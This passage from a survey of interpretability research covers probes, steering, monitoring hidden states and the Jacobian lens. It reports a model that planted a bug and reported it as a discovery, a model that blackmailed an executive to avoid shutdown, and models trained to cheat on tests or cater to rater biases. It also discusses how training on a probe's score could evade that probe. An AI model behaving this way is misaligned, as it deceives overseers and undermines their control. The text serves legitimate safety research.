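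The risk to other abilities is hard to judge because the experiments don't cover abilities such as recalling facts or writing prose. On new coin and multiplication examples, removing a head mostly left correct predictions intact. Removing the wrong head could do harm, since one task may need a head that hinders another. For Qwen2.5-7B, the small model chose a suitable head to remove for 80% of errors in familiar tasks and 53% in new ones. On a set of longer word problems, the gains for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini were only 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points.

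A simpler version, with one head chosen in advance for each task, also worked on the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its average accuracy on three tasks rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and its responses became 14% shorter.

### When a readable signal doesn't help

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports much less success with medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The researchers gave two models 400 short cases, 200 written by a physician and 200 taken from real patients' messages. Physicians classified 144 as hazards, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of these. Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, flagged 51. Yet a linear probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

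The researchers tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. In Steerling, they set 20 concepts associated with the hazard to fixed values. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and set 20 hazard-related features to their average level in detected hazards. The other two methods, also in Qwen, were almost the same. In both, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected hazards, then added a multiple of the difference at the last token. They called this activation patching at layer 22 and a truthfulness separator vector at layer 23.

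| Method, strongest reported setting | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept results cover only the physician-written cases. Changing hazard concepts was no better than changing random ones. The direction at layer 23 did best, but only at ten times the standard strength. At the standard strength, it corrected five cases and lost five that had been correct, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven.

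The table also leaves out the harmless cases. A method that made the model flag every message would correct all the missed hazards and lose none of those it already caught, so its effect on false alarms matters too.

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen represents and what it does. They subtracted the share of hazards Qwen flagged, 45%, from the probe's AUROC of 98%, but these are different measures and can't be subtracted. The 45% also depends on a keyword search of the model's replies, and an improved search raised it to 73%.

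The AUROC may also overstate what the model represents. Of the physician's cases, 132 were hazards, compared with 12 of the real messages. A probe that detected only which source a case came from would rank a hazard above a harmless case with probability 132/144 × 188/256 ≈ 0.67. Counting ties as half adds another 0.15, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe scored higher, at least 0.95 at every layer, but because that includes the earliest layer, much of its success may come from the wording of the cases.

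The autoencoder result is weak evidence against feature steering in general. On average, 1,455 features were active at each token, which is hardly sparse, and changing 20 of them may have been too small an intervention. The paper attributes the lack of any effect to later layers compensating for the change, but it doesn't test this.

The study shows that a probe can read a property almost perfectly without providing a reliable way to change the model's behaviour. It also suggests that steering a finished model has fundamental limits, but two models and one task are too little evidence for that. TCR, for example, chooses a different intervention for each context, whereas the study used the same directions in Qwen for every patient.

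### Choosing between steps

Software can also use a probe's score to choose among several attempts. Yuan and colleagues tried this on complete solutions, with little success. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) scored individual steps instead and trained on far more data, using three solutions to each of 10,800 maths problems.

Their probe is a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters. Its main version reads hidden states from all layers at every token of a step and estimates the chance that the step is correct. The labels came from DeepSeek-R1 or from the model itself, which had access to the right answer when it judged its own steps. The usual alternative is a process reward model, a separate language model that scores the text of each step. The probe was compared with process reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

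For Qwen3-8B, the probes found wrong steps in maths about as well as the best process reward models, and did better on planning and general questions. How much the final answers improved depended on how the researchers used the scores.

Generating 10 solutions per problem (5 for planning) and keeping the one the probe scored highest raised average accuracy over eight tasks from 59.8% to between 61.9% and 62.8%, depending on the version of the probe. Choosing with the best process reward models gave 61.5%. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given about 76%.

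They also tried beam search, which keeps five partial solutions, generates five continuations of each, and retains the best five of the resulting 25. Across seven tasks, the best probe reached 76.6%, compared with about 68% for single attempts. Much of the gain came from formal proofs and scheduling. But on MATH, all four versions scored 82 to 90%, below the 92.4% for a single attempt, possibly because repeated selection favours steps that the probe overrates.

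When Qwen3-1.7B wrote long chains of thought, the probe did no better than a simpler signal, the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens. Using either one to choose the best of ten solutions raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%, while using one process reward model raised it to 63.0%.

The probe runs 2.6 to 25 times faster than leading process reward models, but generating the extra solutions takes just as much computation. The probe also has to be retrained for each language model because it depends on that model's hidden states.

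### Training on mistakes and their corrections

Selecting among a model's outputs leaves the model as likely to make mistakes as before. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead trained models from scratch to correct mistakes while generating a solution. They used synthetic school maths problems, in which a program can check every step. The typical mistake is to start computing a quantity before working out the others it depends on.

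*Physics of Language Models* first tried using a probe on models trained only on correct solutions. Just after the model names the next quantity, the probe predicts whether that quantity is ready to compute. It was right 99% of the time over all possible quantities, but it recognised only about 60% of the model's mistakes. An earlier part of the series (2024) found that these mistakes mainly occur when the hidden states already misrepresent a quantity as ready or necessary. A probe that reads those states may therefore miss the mistakes.

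When the probe detected a mistake, software deleted the sentence and the model tried again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy more than beam search based on the model's own probabilities did. But the model still had to find the right step by chance.

The researchers then put mistakes into the training text, each followed immediately by a correction. Even when half the steps in the training text contained a mistake, the trained models rarely made mistakes when solving problems, and they solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. The researchers didn't have to exclude the mistaken words from what the models learned to predict.

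The timing of the training mattered, as it did for the mechanisms that models learned for shuffled objects. If a model had first been trained on error-free solutions, adjusting a small number of its parameters was enough to teach it to detect mistakes, but not to correct them. Learning to correct them required either corrections in the original training data or extensive retraining of all the parameters. These experiments predate most current reasoning models, which learn to backtrack through reinforcement learning or from other models' chains of thought.

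### Rewarding the signal itself

Basu and colleagues propose fine-tuning models using directions that probes identify. A developer could also use a probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the probe detects fewer errors. This would provide feedback on tasks where nobody can check the answers. But training changes the hidden states that the probe reads, and could raise the reward without improving the reasoning.

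Suppose a linear probe scores wrong steps 2 and right steps 0, and flags any step that scores above 1. If training shifts all hidden states so that every score falls by 2, wrong steps score 0 and right steps −2, so the probe flags nothing. If shifts in that direction don't affect later layers, the model's answers stay the same, including the wrong ones. The probe still ranks wrong steps above right ones, so its AUROC is unchanged and a new threshold would fix it. If training instead lowered only the scores of wrong steps to 0, all steps would score the same and no threshold could separate them.

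Making fewer mistakes would also increase the reward, so the probe's signal need not deteriorate. The outcome may depend on how strongly the developer optimises for the probe's score and whether the reward also includes checked answers. Liu and Chen's experiments give some reason for caution, because when they searched for any direction that produced the expected answer, they often found one that worked through a route the model does not normally use.

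To detect such a change, a developer would need to test both the old probe and a newly trained one on labelled mistakes from the model after training. If only the new probe works, the information is still present but in a different form. If neither works, the information may be gone, or a probe of that kind may no longer be able to read it. Training on written corrections is safer in this respect because it doesn't directly reward a low error score, though it can still change the hidden states enough to make an old probe unreliable.

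## Monitoring a model by reading what it represents

A monitor only has to alert someone to a mistake, not repair it. But the probes in the previous sections mostly produce a single score, such as the chance that a step is wrong, and the person who receives the alert can learn very little from that score about what happened.

Monitoring a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought covers only what the model writes. The models that Phan and colleagues tested often recovered from a mistake without mentioning it, and a model can also take several reasoning steps before it writes anything. Some researchers therefore try to read from hidden states which facts the model has taken from a text or which concepts it is working with.

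### Who lives where

Suppose a text states that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, and the model later calls Laura the nurse because of gender bias. If a monitor could read "Greg is a nurse" from the model's hidden states, it could detect the conflict. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a tool for this and tests it on Tulu-2-13B, a chat version of Llama 2.

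The researchers trained four small probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. A separate probe for every possible statement would be impractical, since 50 names and 50 jobs already make 2,500 pairs. Each probe has one direction per value, which is the average hidden state for that value minus the average over all values. At every token, the probe returns the value whose direction best matches the hidden state, or nothing if no match is strong enough.

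The result is a list of words: Greg, nurse, Laura, physicist. To pair them up, the method uses the binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier. That work could measure only the difference between two labels. The new method looks for all the directions that carry labels:

1. The researchers move the two people's labels to their midpoint, and do the same for the two attributes. The model can no longer tell who goes with what, and gives the right answer half of the time.
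2. They push the two people's hidden states apart along a direction x and the attributes' hidden states apart along a direction y.
3. They measure the average probability of the right answer, F(x, y). It should rise above 0.5 only if x and y belong together.

Differentiating F once with respect to x and once with respect to y gives a matrix that records which directions belong together. The strongest of these directions form the "binding subspace". Two hidden states that are similar within this subspace are probably bound, so the method assigns each country, occupation and food to the most similar name. Swapping two people's components in the subspace also swapped their attributes. This worked with three people too, although the researchers had derived the subspace from texts about two.

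They trained the probes on simple template sentences containing six facts about two people. For the test, GPT-3.5 rewrote such texts as short stories and translated them into Spanish. The score was the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements that appear in both the probes' list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the probes produce six statements and five are correct, the two lists share five of seven distinct statements, for a score of 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

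On the stories and translations, the probes scored within 10% of directly asking the model, so asking is at least as good when the model answers faithfully. The probes are meant for cases when it doesn't. Feng and colleagues tested three: prompt injections (instructions planted in the input to mislead the model), backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour) and gender bias. In all three, the statements from the probes were more faithful to the text than the model's output.

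That shows the model processed the text correctly, but not that it relied on the extracted facts when it answered. Some of the robustness may also be automatic. A misleading instruction that comes after "Greg is a nurse" can't alter the hidden states at those words, because information moves only from left to right.

This early result comes from one model and a fixed list of names and attributes, in situations that don't change. Reading a changing situation would be harder. Tang and colleagues found no readable record of all seven boxes at the last token, even in Llama-3.1-70B, so a complete list of current facts may not exist in one place. Feng's team proposes studying state changes next.

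In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) refine earlier accounts of binding. They report a small subspace that works somewhat like a table, with one cell for each combination of an entity and a relation. The model retrieves an attribute from the matching cell. A monitor might be able to read such a table, but turning the mechanism into a working detector would take further work.

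### The Jacobian lens

A propositional probe can find only values that someone listed in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic use the model's whole vocabulary as the list. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method improves on the logit lens, which works less well in earlier layers because models represent the same content differently there. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference by measuring what a small change to a hidden state does to the end of the network:

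J = average of (change in final hidden state ÷ small change in hidden state at this layer).

Since both states are vectors, J is a matrix, with one number for the effect of each component on each other component. The average covers effects at the same token and at all later ones, over 1,000 prompts. The lens then reads a hidden state h as

token scores = softmax(W × normalised(J × h)),

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn final hidden states into logits.

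A representation of a spider might raise the score of "8" in a question about legs, but not in most other texts. Averaging over many prompts therefore leaves the representation's general tendency to make the model produce a particular word, whether immediately or later.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of enough J-lens vectors could describe almost any hidden state. The J-space therefore includes only what a few of these vectors, typically at most 25, can produce when added with positive weights. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in hidden states. Its content is meaningful from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where the readings switch to the predicted next word.

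The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that many brain processes share. Gurnee's team argues that the J-space has a similar function in language models, but takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

### Steps the model did not write down

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the hidden states' components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind changed the answer to match the new concept in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the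 smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. Swapping the concept ("spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"). If the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

The best evidence that the J-space is special comes from directions found without the lens. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged hidden states over varied prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the resulting direction into a part inside the J-space, which held about 10 to 15% of its variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they swapped the outside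 part again but held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect had passed through the J-space.

The lens can also show steps in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49 immediately, but 21 reaches the top of the readings first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49.

To test the J-space as a whole, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, while performance on sentiment judgments and multiple-choice questions barely declined. Performance on grade-school maths fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written steps apparently replace some of what the model would otherwise hold internally, so a chain of thought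 remains informative when a problem is too long to solve without one.

Some processing bypasses the J-space even when the relevant word is there. When the model was asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap. The team calls such processing automatic and warns that a well-practised harmful behaviour could become automatic too, in which case the lens might miss it.

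### Reading for deception

Gurnee's team also used the lens to audit models. In one test, Opus 4.6 looked for a bug in some code, found none, and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

In another scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words like the last two. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. This helps in interpreting safety tests, because good behaviour may partly depend on the model recognising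 that the situation is artificial. It is a weaker demonstration of monitoring, because in most runs the model's written reasoning contained the same information.

Two models with deliberately implanted faults provide a more controlled test. One had learned to cater to biases in the system that rated its answers, and to conceal this. The lens detected "reward" and "bias" at the start of this model's replies, even when the question was neutral, such as a multiplication. It detected neither word in a comparison model, and the logit lens detected neither in the faulty model.

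The other model had first trained on documents about cheating in programming tasks and had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "secretly" and "trick" often appeared at the start of its replies, but almost never in a comparison model. But these words already appeared strongly after the training on documents, before the reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect the subject of the documents rather than an intention to cheat. In both cases the researchers also knew what fault to look for, which an auditor of a new model would not.

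Training can change the readings along with the behaviour. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked for one. Its average dishonesty score on reports about fabricated bugs then fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even without an interruption, and words such as "honestly" became more common in the J-space. Removing 176 related directions brought the score back to 0.22, so in this case the words accompanied a real improvement. A developer can't assume that they always will, just as with a probe whose score serves as a reward.

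### What the lens misses

The lens can only show concepts that fit into one token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A concept with no short name may not appear at all. The researchers can't make sense of some readings and don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. In the first third of the network the lens finds almost nothing, which could be a limitation of the method or a fact about the model.

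It also produces a list of words without the relations between them, so "fake" could refer to the model's own plan, a document it is reading or the whole test. In the planted-bug case it referred to the model's plan, but when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, "fake" and "fraud" described the results. A monitor that raised an alarm at "fake" would treat both cases alike. Propositional probes can represent who did what, but only for the relations they were built to detect, and nobody seems to have combined the two methods.

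Most of the evidence comes from the company that developed both the lens and the models. Outsiders can apply the lens to open models. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one, but this is not an independent test of the lens as a monitor.

### When most alarms are false

Whatever a monitor reads, its usefulness depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose a model writes 10,000 reasoning steps, of which 1% are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong steps and flags 5% of the right ones:

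| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right steps | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about one in seven, are real. For at least half to be real, the detector would have to flag at most 0.8% of the correct steps. Longer solutions are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If false alarms were independent, a correct solution of 50 steps would trigger at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

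The detector could still help choose which steps to check. Someone who examined the 575 flagged steps would find 80 of the 100 mistakes while reading less than 6% of the text. A second detector with the same error rates could narrow the selection to 64 wrong steps and about 25 right ones if the two detectors' errors were independent, which is unlikely if both respond to difficult steps. Graph-based verification takes too much computation to run on every step, but it could serve as a second check.

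A detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false positives. *BASIS* (2026) describes detectors for prompt injections. On a sentiment task with Qwen3-0.6B, one detector had an AUROC of 0.970 and caught 94.5% of the breaches, but its main false-positive measure was 15.6%.

Small tests can't establish that false alarms are rare enough. The test of the cheating model included 40 programming requests. If a detector raised no alarms on that many harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7% (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 5%). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless cases without an alarm.

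A probe's error rate can also change as the model generates text. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of film reviews with 87.4% accuracy on the prompt, but only 75.4% at the twentieth generated token. An alarm threshold chosen for one token position may therefore be wrong for another.

### Predicting failures before they happen

Most of the detectors so far look for a mistake the model has already made. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), the task is instead to predict whether a model that has solved a problem will also solve altered versions of it. The models come from the best entries in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) competition.

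For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that computes the answer from its inputs. In one geometry problem, the inputs are the side lengths of a triangle. The organisers can then change the lengths, compute the new answer with the program, and check whether the model still answers correctly. They count a solution as not robust if the model fails on most of the variants, and leave out unclear cases. A model that fails on a substantial minority of variants could still count as robust.

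The design avoids one weakness of the correctness probes. Because the model has solved every original problem, a method can't succeed by separating right answers from wrong ones. It might still succeed by learning which models are generally reliable or which problems are hard. The organisers plan to report results for each model separately, which should help to detect the first shortcut.

Two published baselines for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, were tested on a small validation sample where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt reached 58.4% (± 7.5 points), barely distinguishable from guessing even with the best layer selected. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it wrote its chain of thought reached 69.2% (± 10.1 points). The probe's task was harder because it used the model's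 state before the solution began.

The competition allows any signal, including token probabilities, so an entry could win without explaining how the model reasons. To show that interpretability helps, an entry would have to use hidden states or circuits to beat the confidence baseline. The hidden test set has 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or roughly 240 cases. If these cases were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider because every model gets the same problems, so a small difference between top entries will be weak evidence that one is better. The organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026.
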